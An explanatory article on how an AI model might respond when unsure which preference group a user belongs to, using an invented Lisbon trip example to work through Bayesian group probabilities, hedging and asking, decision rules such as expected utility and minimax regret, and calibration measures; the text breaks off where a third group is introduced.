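# How an AI assistant should act when it is unsure which preference group a user belongs to

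## Preference groups, group probabilities and the possible responses

Most requests to AI assistants leave out much of what the person wants. Some travellers who type "Plan three days in Lisbon for me" want a hostel, free museum hours and cheap lunch counters, while others want a fine hotel, a private guide and a table at a restaurant that needs booking weeks ahead. A plan that suits one traveller may be nearly useless to another, and the assistant can't tell from the request which kind of traveller is asking. How it should respond is a question for research on personalisation and on pluralistic alignment, which studies how AI systems should handle lasting disagreement among the people they serve.

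*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses trip planning as a running example, with budget and luxury travellers as the two types. The assistant knows roughly what visitors to the city tend to like, while the traveller knows her own tastes but not the city, so she may be unable to name her type even if she wanted to. The problem also arises in health questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical therapist and a patient who both ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, while the patient wants plain instructions, and the ideal answer for one hinders the other.

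A preference group is a set of people who rank the possible answers in a similar way, such as budget travellers or luxury travellers. Some researchers use a stricter definition. In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025), each user has a preference vector, a list of numbers for how much each feature of an answer matters to that user, and two users share a group exactly when their vectors are identical. According to a footnote, though, real members of a group are only similar, so the looser definition fits actual people better.

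### Labelled and latent groups

A labelled group is one that somebody could name before seeing any choices, such as people over 60, residents of Portugal or Republican voters. These labels correlate with differences in taste. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranked language models by the preferences of people in different demographic groups, then measured how far a model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average gap was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political affiliations and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Age also matters for safety. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic wants the model to weigh the likelihood that it is talking with a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive information.

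Researchers find latent groups, which have no labels at first, by collecting many people's choices and using a clustering algorithm to group those who chose alike. Anthropic did something similar when it invited members of the public to propose and vote on rules for an AI system through Polis, an online platform that groups participants by their votes. According to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023), participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Polis found two opinion groups, although most statements drew a high degree of consensus.

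Preference clusters often don't match demographic groups. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clustered annotators by how they judged whether tweets were sexist. In the English part of the data, it found no significant association between a person's cluster and their gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. It tested each attribute separately, so a combination of attributes might still be somewhat predictive. The paper also cites earlier work in which demographic attributes explained roughly 8% of the variation in such judgments. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) similarly found that clusters built from raters' own judgments predicted their ratings better than the best single demographic grouping of comparable size. Where a demographic attribute did predict ratings well, the clusters closely resembled that demographic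 grouping.

A cluster that improves prediction may have no name. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a component which predicts people's comparisons well need not correspond to any stable value, community or social group. Before anyone treats it as a constituency, they would want it to reappear when researchers resample the data and to hold up on new questions. In the model that Park and colleagues study, the assistant can ask only about particular features of the answer, not about the group itself, partly because the group may have no name and partly because a user may not want to disclose, say, her finances. A traveller can tell the assistant whether she prefers the castle or cafés on the first morning, but she can't tell it whether she is in cluster 2.

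### From a prior to group probabilities

Before the Lisbon traveller has given any sign of her tastes, the assistant has only a prior, the share of each group among people who make such requests. Suppose 70% are budget travellers and 30% luxury travellers (all the Lisbon figures are invented). She then adds that she would like to be near good restaurants, a remark that 20% of budget travellers and 40% of luxury travellers would make. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's prior by the probability of the evidence within that group, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

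$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_h P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

Here $g$ is a group, $e$ is the evidence, and the sum runs over every group $h$ on the assistant's list. Budget travellers get 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and luxury travellers get 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives group probabilities of about 54% and 46%. Budget is still the more likely group, but the margin is too small for most people to rely on when planning a holiday.

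The assistant can update on further evidence in the same way. If the traveller then asks about the metro from the airport, and 60% of budget travellers but only 20% of luxury travellers would do so, the probability of "budget" rises to about 78%. Repeating this multiplication for each piece of evidence assumes that the pieces are independent within a group. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) makes the same assumption about a user's successive choices. The assumption is strong, because people who ask about the metro also tend to ask about the bus pass, and an assistant that counts the two remarks as separate evidence will become overconfident.

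Evidence changes the group probabilities more when it is much more common in one group than in another, so one unusual taste can outweigh several ordinary ones. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) describes a recommender system whose user likes an exotic category that only a small subset of user types favour. After that one "like", the user probably belongs to that subset. Conversations rarely provide such strong evidence. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used a language model to grade how far posts from a Reddit forum revealed the author's demographic group, on a five-step scale: stated outright, clear, probable, weak, or no basis at all. When the evidence is "probable" or weaker, an assistant has to decide how to handle the uncertainty.

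At the start of an exchange, the assistant may have no evidence about which group the user belongs to, which researchers call a cold start. The group probabilities then equal the prior, so they depend entirely on where the prior came from. *Agentic-Priors* takes the prior from population data where such data exist, and otherwise uses an uninformed starting point. Bose and colleagues note that a cold start can also occur with a long-standing user, because a new task can depend on preferences that earlier conversations did not cover.

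The assistant can predict a single preference without deciding which group the user belongs to. If 10% of budget travellers and 60% of luxury travellers want a private guide, weighting those figures by the group probabilities of 54% and 46% gives a probability of about 33% that this traveller wants one. Bose and colleagues use this averaging in a version of their system with a fixed set of user types. The 54% can be trusted only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 54% of all travellers who receive that figure turn out to be budget travellers.

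### Three kinds of doubt

The 54–46 split represents the assistant's uncertainty about which known group the traveller belongs to. More evidence can reduce that uncertainty, whether the assistant asks for it or waits for it.

She may also belong to neither group. Suppose she is travelling for work and first asks for receipts that carry her employer's tax number. Perhaps 1 in 1,000 budget travellers and 5 in 1,000 luxury travellers would ask for that. Starting from the 70–30 prior, Bayes' rule puts the probability of "luxury" at 68%, although almost nobody in either group would make this request. The final division makes the probabilities of the listed groups sum to 1, so the result doesn't show that the request was improbable in every group.

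Forensic anthropologists report a second number to catch this, called typicality, which is roughly the share of a group's members who would lie at least as far from the group's average. *Identification of a decedent in a 103-year-old homicide case using forensic anthropology* used the program Fordisc to compare 33 measurements of a skeleton with four reference samples: white men, white women, black men and black women. The probability for white men was 0.919, but the typicality was 0.01 or less. The skeleton was much closer to the white male sample than to the other three, but it would still have been very unusual in that sample.

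Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied the same problem with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm down to keep a cup near the table, but the robot's list of possible preferences does not include distance from the table. Methods that only spread probability over the list treat the push as evidence about which listed preference the person has, without testing whether any of them is right. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot also estimate β, which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the listed preferences. β is zero for someone acting at random and grows without limit as behaviour approaches the optimum. If β is low for every preference on the list, the list is probably missing something. They acknowledge that the check can fail when a listed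 preference happens to explain the push fairly well. The misfit then looks like ordinary noise, and only much more input from the person can expose it.

A user who falls between two groups may need a different response from one who falls outside them all. *A phenotype-driven and evidence-governed framework for knowledge graph enrichment and hypotheses discovery* (2026) describes a system that matches people to behavioural types. It gave one new case a similarity of 0.57 to one type and 0.35 to another. The system separately flags cases with low similarity and high anomaly scores as possible members of a type that nobody has yet described. An assistant could offer the traveller who falls between two groups a choice between two concrete options. Both options would be wrong for the business traveller, who fits none of the groups, so an open question about the purpose of the trip is more likely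 to help.

Even if the assistant knew a user's group for certain, it could not be sure what that user wants, because members of a group differ. Park and colleagues model this by giving every traveller the typical wishes of her group and then reversing each wish with a probability p, which is below one half. Their budget traveller, for example, may splurge on an activity or two. If p is 0.1 and there are ten features to decide, a plan that matches the group's typical wishes gets one feature wrong on average, and only about 35% of the group's members would find nothing to change. More evidence about the group would not help with this, so the assistant has to ask about particular features, such as an expensive dinner, or make the plan easy to change.

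*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gives some idea of how common such variation is. It compares real answers from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, with answers that language models generated for the same demographic subgroups. More than 95% of members shared one opinion in 40% of the real subgroups on abortion and in 30% on immigration. In most subgroups, therefore, at least 5% of members did not hold the most common opinion. The models often gave the majority answer with a much higher probability than real members did, so an assistant that relies on such a model to describe a group is likely to be too confident about each member.

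### What the assistant can do

The Lisbon traveller has a 54% chance of belonging to the budget group and a 46% chance of belonging to the other. The assistant can commit, which means sending the budget plan as if she certainly belonged to that group. Or it can ask, for instance, whether she would prefer a hostel in the centre or a hotel with a view, and plan once she has replied. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

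The remaining options are forms of hedging, answers meant to serve more than one group tolerably. A compromise answer might propose a mid-priced hotel, or a cheap bed and one lavish dinner. A spread of perspectives presents several alternatives in one reply, such as a budget plan and a luxury plan or, on a contested moral question, the range of reasonable views. In an example of this from Anthropic's guidance, a business has told Claude to use only formal English, and a user writes in French. If nothing shows what the business meant, Claude might reply formally in both languages. A consensus answer includes only what members of every group find acceptable, which for Lisbon could be the castle, the riverside walk and the old trams. Choosing among all these responses requires a decision rule, a principle for weighing what each group stands to gain or lose.

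*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) classifies the responses slightly differently. It divides asking into two kinds: eliciting a preference the user has never stated, and confirming one that the context has left unclear. If a user has mentioned preferring savoury food, the assistant can confirm by asking whether that still holds today, or hedge by suggesting both a savoury galette place and a deli with hot sandwiches. The assistant can also recalibrate, which means dropping an old preference once the user contradicts it.

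Compromise can also arise without anyone choosing it. Developers commonly train a model on many people's comparisons between pairs of answers, condensed into a single score per answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions this procedure ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose there are four Lisbon plans: budget, mid-priced, luxury, and a badly organised version of the mid-priced one. Each group ranks its own plan first, the mid-priced plan second, the badly organised one third and the other group's plan last. If 54% of people are budget travellers, the budget plan wins 54% of its comparisons and the mid-priced plan wins 67%, so the mid-priced plan ranks first although it is nobody's favourite. Without the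 badly organised plan, the budget plan would win by 54% to 50%. Some developers deliberately aim for compromise by training a single model, called a compromise policy, to serve all groups when membership will be unknown in use.

Three terms that recur in this literature come from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question.
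- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the differences with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic answer would cover the cases for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would argue consistently from that priority. If half the population favoured broad expansion, a distributionally pluralistic model would favour it in half of its answers.

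Overton pluralism is the formal counterpart of the spread of perspectives, and an assistant can offer it without knowing which group the user belongs to. Steerable pluralism requires somebody to have already picked the perspective, and in the Lisbon case nobody has. Distributional pluralism suits tasks such as simulating a survey, but applied to one traveller it would mean choosing her plan at random, with a 54% chance of a budget plan. Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching a population's frequencies does not guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user.

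## One uncertain user under six decision rules

Before the Lisbon traveller had given any sign of her tastes, there was a 70% chance that she belonged to the budget group (group A) rather than the luxury group (group B). In this example, the assistant can send any of four answers. The table shows each answer's payoff to a member of each group, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 10 (ideal). All the numbers are invented.

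| Answer | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Expected payoff (A at 0.7) | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to A | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 7 |
| Tailored to B | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 1 | 9 |
| Spread of perspectives | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 3 |
| Consensus | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Regret is how much worse a group does under the chosen answer than under the best answer for that group. The spread gives members of A 7 out of a possible 10 and members of B 6 out of a possible 9, so its regret is 3 for each group.

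The simplest rule is to commit to the likeliest group. If $p_g$ is the probability of group $g$ and $u(a,g)$ is the payoff of answer $a$ to that group, the assistant picks

$$\hat g = \arg\max_g p_g, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a u(a,\hat g)$$

where arg max means the option with the largest value. The likeliest group is A, so the assistant sends the answer tailored to A. The payoffs to B never enter the calculation, and the assistant would send the same plan even if it did luxury travellers real harm.

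Expected utility weights each payoff by the probability of the group that would receive it:

$$EU(a) = \sum_g p_g\,u(a,g)$$

The answer tailored to A has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, against 6.7 for the spread, so the assistant again commits to A. But the two rules can lead to different choices. If the answer tailored to A were worth −2 to B instead of 2, its expected payoff would drop to 6.4. An assistant maximising expected utility would then send the spread, while one that follows the most likely group would still commit to A.

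### How sure the assistant must be to commit

A developer can restate expected utility as confidence thresholds. Let $p$ be the probability that the user belongs to group A. The answer tailored to A has an expected payoff of $10p + 2(1 - p) = 2 + 8p$, and the spread has an expected payoff of $7p + 6(1 - p) = 6 + p$. The answer tailored to A therefore beats the spread when $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. The answer tailored to B has an expected payoff of $9 - 8p$ and beats the spread when $p$ is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 4/7, the spread is best.

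The traveller's remark about restaurants lowered the probability of "budget" to 54%, which is in that middle range. Her question about the metro then raised it to 78%, enough to justify a budget plan. The consensus answer never ranks first under this rule, because it is worth 6.2 whatever p is and the best of the other three is always worth at least 6.33.

The threshold depends on the stakes. Compared with the spread, committing to A gains 3 points for a member of A and loses 4 for a member of B. If the gain is $G$ and the loss is $L$, the assistant should commit when

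$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

For a question about medicines, the gain might be 3 and the loss 40, which would raise the threshold to 93%. A fixed confidence level such as 80% would therefore be too cautious for some requests and too bold for others.

Engineers worked out a similar rule for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, looked for the decisions with the lowest expected risk when wear and noise corrupt the print. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for rejecting (declining to read) a character. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of classes. If a wrong reading has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should reject a character when no class has a probability above 1 − c. With c at 0.3, it reads a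 character only when one class has a probability above 70%.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a more general rule, in which some errors can be more serious than others. The machine should reject when the expected loss of its best guess exceeds the loss from rejecting. For the assistant, sending the spread is equivalent to rejecting, and regret can serve as the loss. Committing to A causes no regret if the guess is right and 7 points if it is wrong, so its expected loss is 7(1 − p). The spread causes 3 points of regret in either case. Setting 7(1 − p) equal to 3 gives the threshold of 4/7 again. At p = 0.7, the expected loss from committing is 2.1, which is less than 3, so the assistant commits. The match with Chow's rule is exact only because the spread causes the same regret for both groups.

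Putting a price on rejection can be difficult. Franc and his co-authors give the example of errors and rejections that have costs in different units. They analyse two ways around this:

- The developer sets the highest average loss that is tolerable among the cases the machine decides, and the machine decides as many cases as it can within that limit.
- The developer sets the share of cases that the machine must decide, and the machine keeps the average loss among them as low as possible.

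They prove that both versions, like Chow's, lead to a threshold on expected loss, sometimes with a random choice for cases exactly on the threshold. A developer who can't say how bad a needless spread is could therefore require the assistant to commit for 80% of users and derive the threshold from that. All these results assume correct probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

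### Asking before answering

The assistant can also ask the user which kind of answer she wants. If she replies truthfully, a member of A gets 10 and a member of B gets 9, so the expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. Without the question, the best the assistant could expect was 7.6. The value of information is the difference:

$$VOI = \sum_g p_g \max_a u(a,g) \;-\; \max_a \sum_g p_g\,u(a,g)$$

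In this example, a truthful reply raises the expected payoff by 2.1 points, so asking is worthwhile if the user loses less than 2.1 points in time and patience. If the assistant is already 95% sure the user belongs to group A, a truthful reply raises the expected payoff from 9.6 to 9.95, so asking is worthwhile only if the user loses less than 0.35 points.

A truthful reply is worth the expected regret of the best answer available without it, which is why the expected loss from committing was also 2.1. A reply is worth the most, 3 points, in the middle range, where the spread is best. So if asking a question loses fewer than 3 points, the spread is never the best response, because asking loses less. If asking loses 1 point, the assistant should ask whenever p is between 1/9 and 6/7, and otherwise commit.

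On these numbers, hedging makes sense only when asking is too burdensome or won't work. Asking can fail because the groups have no names that a user would recognise, as in the situation Park and colleagues study, or because nobody is there to reply, as when a program sends the request overnight. The reply may also be unreliable. Suppose members of both groups give the right reply only 80% of the time. After the reply "A", the probability of A rises to 90% and the assistant commits. After the reply "B", it falls only to 37%, so the assistant sends the spread. The expected payoff is then 8.14, which makes the question worth 0.54 points, about a quarter of its value with a truthful reply. An assistant in use has to estimate both how reliable the reply will be and how much of a burden the question is.

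### Rules that ignore the probabilities

Under maximin, the assistant looks at the worst payoff that each answer could have and picks the answer whose worst payoff is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_g u(a,g)$$

That is the consensus answer, which gives every user 6.2. Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best that the group could have had, and the assistant picks the answer with the smallest maximum regret:

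$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_g \left[\max_b u(b,g) - u(a,g)\right]$$

Minimax regret selects the spread, which has a maximum regret of 3. Maximin and minimax regret differ most when no answer serves some group well. If every answer were worth between 0 and 1 to group B, an assistant following maximin would choose almost entirely for B's sake. Under minimax regret, B would have little influence, because the choice of answer would make little difference to it.

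Minimax regret is popular in research on preference elicitation, where a system learns what someone wants by asking questions. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) describes systems that know only bounds on the user's preferences and recommend the option with the smallest worst-case loss within those bounds. It also describes Bayesian systems, which assign a probability to each possible set of preferences and usually recommend the option with the greatest expected utility. Campigotto and his co-authors object that the minimax regret systems they review cannot handle inaccurate or contradictory replies. If a system treats each reply as a firm bound, one careless reply can rule out what the user wants.

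The best argument for these rules is that they need no probabilities, which is useful when an assistant's estimates are little better than guesses. They also protect the smaller group. A single user who didn't know her own type might accept the gamble of committing to A. But across 1,000 users who give the same evidence, 700 get an answer worth 10 and 300, all members of B, get one worth 2. The spread would give members of A 7 and members of B 6. A developer who thinks it unfair that the same group always gets the worse answer has a reason to give up some expected payoff. That reason is stronger when training one model for everybody, because members of every group will certainly use it. In that case, minimax regret can serve as the training objective.

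But both rules still give the same answer even when the assistant is 99.9% sure the user belongs to group A. Under maximin, it would still send the consensus answer. Of 1,000 such users, 999 would each lose 3.8 points so that one could gain 4.2. Minimax regret would also have the assistant ask any question that lowers the user's score by less than 3 points, although the reply would raise expected utility by only 0.007 of a point. An assistant that followed either rule strictly would keep asking people things they had already made clear.

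The results also depend on which groups are listed. Suppose a developer adds a third group, which contains one user in a million and values both tailored answers at 3 and both hedged answers at 1. Every answer except the one tailored to A now has a worst payoff of 1, so under maximin the assistant switches from the consensus answer to the one tailored to A. Minimax regret also depends on which answers are listed. Suppose the assistant could also write an extravagant plan worth 11 to B and 0 to A. It would not send that plan, which has a regret of 10 for A, but the plan raises B's best possible payoff from 9 to 11. The maximum regret becomes 5 for the spread and 4.8 for the consensus answer, so the assistant switches from the spread to the consensus answer.

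Even for a developer who cares only about the worst-off group, the consensus answer is not clearly best. An assistant that sent the spread nine times out of ten, and the answer tailored to B the other time, would give members of A 6.4 on average and members of B 6.3, both above the 6.2 that the consensus answer guarantees. But a budget traveller who happened to get the luxury plan would get something worth only 1 to her, so whether the random policy is better depends on whether the guarantee is meant for groups or for each person.

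### Comparing payoffs between groups

So far the calculations have treated a point for A as equal to a point for B. Suppose the developer doubles every payoff to B. Members of B would still make the same choices, because the order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. But the expected payoff is now 8.2 for the answer tailored to A and 8.5 for the spread, so the assistant switches to the spread. It does so whenever B's payoffs are multiplied by more than 1.75.

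Doubling B's payoffs also changes the results of the worst-case rules, which swap answers. Maximin now picks the spread, whose worst payoff is 7, against 6.2 for the consensus answer. Minimax regret now picks the consensus answer, whose maximum regret is 5.6, against 6 for the spread. Maximin has a further weakness because it compares levels of payoff as well as differences. Adding 6 points to every payoff to B in the original table doesn't change how expected utility and regret rank the answers, but it makes maximin favour the answer tailored to A. Only the likeliest-group rule gives the same result under all these changes.

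*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that a utility function represents one person's preferences in an arbitrary unit, so the functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka. The paper treats this as formally the same problem faced by someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, when each theory measures the strength of reasons on its own scale.

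Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have debated most of the rules above. In their debate, moral theories replace groups, and choiceworthiness (the strength of the reasons for an option) replaces payoff. The likeliest-group rule corresponds to "my favourite theory", under which people follow the theory they find most credible. This rule is appealing partly because it doesn't require comparing the theories' scales, as Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*.

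In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue against simply following the theory one finds most likely. They imagine someone with 51% credence in a theory on which one option is slightly wrong, and 49% in a theory on which the alternative is gravely wrong. Following the favourite theory would mean accepting a 49% risk of doing something terrible to avoid a minor fault. They also describe a doctor who thinks her patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. Each of two drugs would completely cure one condition but kill a patient with the other, while a third would almost completely cure either. The third drug is the only sensible prescription, although it is not the best drug for either condition. Likewise, a spread or a consensus answer can be the right choice even though no group ranks it first.

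Their other main objection is that the choice depends on how people divide up theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival view should follow utilitarianism. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, the rival becomes her favourite, although her evidence about what to do hasn't changed. The problem is more pressing for preference groups, because a developer often decides how many clusters to look for. Suppose the budget travellers split into students, families and pensioners at about 23% each, all of whom want nearly the same plan. The likeliest group is now luxury travellers at 30%, and the assistant sends the answer with the lowest expected payoff in the table. Expected utility gives the same result before and after the split.

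Gustafsson replies to this objection that if the versions obviously belong together, there must be a principled way to group them, and the rule can use it. For the assistant, that could mean merging all the clusters that want the same answer to the present request. The rule then comes close to choosing the answer most likely to be the user's favourite, a principle known as "my favourite option". MacAskill and Ord show that this principle can lead someone from one option to another and eventually back to the first. In their example, three theories are about equally likely. Two rank option B above A, two rank C above B, and two rank D above C, but all three rank A above D. An assistant that revised a draft plan three times on this principle could end up with a plan that every group likes less than the first draft.

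MacAskill and Ord conclude that people should maximise expected choiceworthiness whenever they can compare the moral theories' scales. They argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts, for which maximising expected utility is the standard approach. The assistant doesn't need that argument, because which group a user belongs to is already a question of fact, but it still has the problem of comparing the groups' scales.

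One response is to rescale every group's payoffs by a fixed formula. The zero-one rule sets each group's worst answer to 0 and its best to 1. Amartya Sen objected that other formulas look just as fair, such as setting the worst to 0 and making the payoffs add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods* defends variance normalisation, which rescales payoffs so that their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the same for everyone, arguing that this most plausibly gives each person or theory an equal say. For the four answers in the table, variance normalisation multiplies B's payoffs by about 1.3 relative to A's. That is below the switching point of 1.75, so the assistant still commits to A. Doubling B's payoffs beforehand would make no difference, because the rescaling would cancel the change.

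The result still depends on which answers are included in the calculation. Suppose there were a fifth answer, worth −10 to A and 6 to B. No sensible assistant would send it, but it would widen the range of A's payoffs so much that the recipe would multiply B's payoffs by about 3.2, and the assistant would switch to the spread. *Statistical normalization methods* therefore favors setting the scale across all the situations a decision-maker might face, which for an assistant would mean many kinds of request. A group can then have more at stake in one request than in another. Gustafsson objects that the weights given to the possible situations are supposed to come from the person's original beliefs, and he doubts that those beliefs should affect what it is right to do now.

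*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by someone who worked on these methods with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, describes the search for a principled recipe as a failure in a certain sense. It also states that lying can influence any such recipe unless one party's preferences alone determine the result. If an assistant learned its payoffs from user ratings, a group could gain influence by giving false ratings.

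A developer has more evidence than a moral philosopher, because the developer can observe how people in each group behave. Members of both groups spend time correcting bad plans, and some give up and leave. If a luxury traveller loses 20 minutes to a wrong answer and a budget traveller loses 10, that is some evidence about how their rating scales compare. It isn't conclusive, since 20 minutes may matter more to one person than to another, but it is better than letting an arbitrary rating scale determine how much weight each group gets.

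Some conclusions require no exchange rate. Gustafsson defended a version of "my favourite theory" with Olle Torpman in 2014 but later rejected it because of the following argument. Someone finds two theories equally credible and is about to receive evidence that will favour one of them, say by 60 to 40. She can then choose an option worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, or a compromise worth 4 on both. If she always follows the favoured theory, her expected result is 3.4 whichever theory is true, because the evidence points the wrong way 40% of the time. If she always compromises, she gets 4, so compromising is the better policy on both theories. Gustafsson shows that the zero-one rule and variance normalisation fail in the same case. He argues that an approach can do better only by comparing the theories' scales or by letting options that are no longer available affect the choice.

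The argument also applies to the four answers in the table. Suppose half of all users belong to each group, and each conversation contains one clue, which points to the right group 55% of the time. If the assistant always commits to the group that the clue favours, members of A get 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 5.95 on average and members of B get 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 2 = 5.85. If it always sends the spread, members of A get 7 and members of B get 6. Both groups do worse when the assistant acts on such weak evidence, so the result doesn't depend on how A's points are weighed against B's.

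## How to measure whether group probabilities can be trusted

Always hedging was better for both groups because the clue pointed to the right group only 55% of the time. If the assistant's probabilities treat the same clue as 80% reliable, it will commit, and both groups will lose by it. A developer can catch such errors by comparing the probabilities with what users turn out to be. That takes some users whose group eventually becomes known, say from the rooms they book. Suppose a travel company has 1,000 of them (these figures are invented too):

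| Forecast of "budget" | Users | Budget travellers among them | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 220 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots forecasts on the horizontal axis against observed frequencies on the vertical axis. For a calibrated assistant, every point lies on the diagonal. In this example, the point for 0.20 is on the diagonal and the other two are 15 percentage points below the diagonal, so the assistant is too confident when it predicts "budget".

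Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of users in each row or "bin":

$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar p_m - \bar y_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ users are in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average forecast and $\bar y_m$ is the share of them who belong to the group. The company's assistant has an ECE of 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.105.

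A low ECE doesn't mean that the forecasts are useful. Of the 1,000 users, 505 are budget travellers, so an assistant that gave everyone a probability of 0.505 would have an ECE of zero without telling anybody apart. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared distance between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a budget traveller and 0 for anyone else:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

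Lower is better. The company's assistant scores 0.219, and the constant forecast scores 0.250. When all users in a bin have the same forecast, the score splits exactly into three terms:

$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\bar p_m - \bar y_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\bar y_m - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

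The last term depends only on $\bar y$, the overall share of budget travellers. Resolution measures how far the share in each bin differs from the overall share, so it is higher when the bins separate budget travellers from other users. For the company, the sum is 0.016 − 0.047 + 0.250 = 0.219. Correcting the forecasts to 0.75, 0.55 and 0.20 would remove the first term and lower the score to 0.203. Any further improvement would require better evidence about the users or better use of that evidence.

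Some versions of the Brier score add up the squared errors for every group, which doubles the score when there are two groups. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, uses this version in an example with ten cases and three classes. The model's score is 0.71, of which miscalibration accounts for 0.19. Removing the miscalibration would lower the score to about 0.52. The best possible model using the same features would score 0.45, so separating the cases better could lower the score by only about another 0.07.

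Log loss is the average of $-\ln p_i(\text{true group})$ over all users, where $p_i(\text{true group})$ is the probability assigned to user $i$'s actual group. The company's assistant scores 0.642, against 0.693 for the constant forecast. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A probability of 0.001 for the true group gives that user a loss of 6.9, and a probability of zero makes the average infinite. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

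### Bins and small samples

Most assistants produce many different probabilities, so the developer has to decide which ones to put in the same bin. Wide bins can hide errors. If half the users in a bin have a forecast of 0.6, half have 0.8, and 70% of each half are budget travellers, the average forecast matches the frequency and the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins make calibrated forecasts look wrong. A bin with one user has an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so if every user had their own bin, a perfectly calibrated assistant with forecasts close to 0.7 would have an ECE of about 0.42.

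Chance has a similar effect in small bins. Among ten users with a correct forecast of 0.7, the observed frequency will be off by 11 percentage points on average. With 1,000 users, it will be off by about one. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, because each counts as positive. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. For the company's three bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.017. The measured 0.105 is clearly higher, but an ECE of 0.02 would not have been evidence of a problem.

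Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues balance the two effects in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) by setting the number of bins near the cube root of the sample size, or about ten bins for 1,000 users. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), Futami and Fujisawa also derive a number of bins that minimises their bound on the bias. In simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, which can leave most cases in the top bin.

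*V-ECE* estimates the error by learning a correction from some users and measuring how much it improves the forecasts for others. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, so the developer should read it as a minimum.

### More than two groups

Suppose the company adds business travellers as a third group. For one batch of users, the assistant gives probabilities of 0.6 for budget, 0.3 for luxury and 0.1 for business. In fact, 60% are budget travellers, 10% luxury and 30% business.

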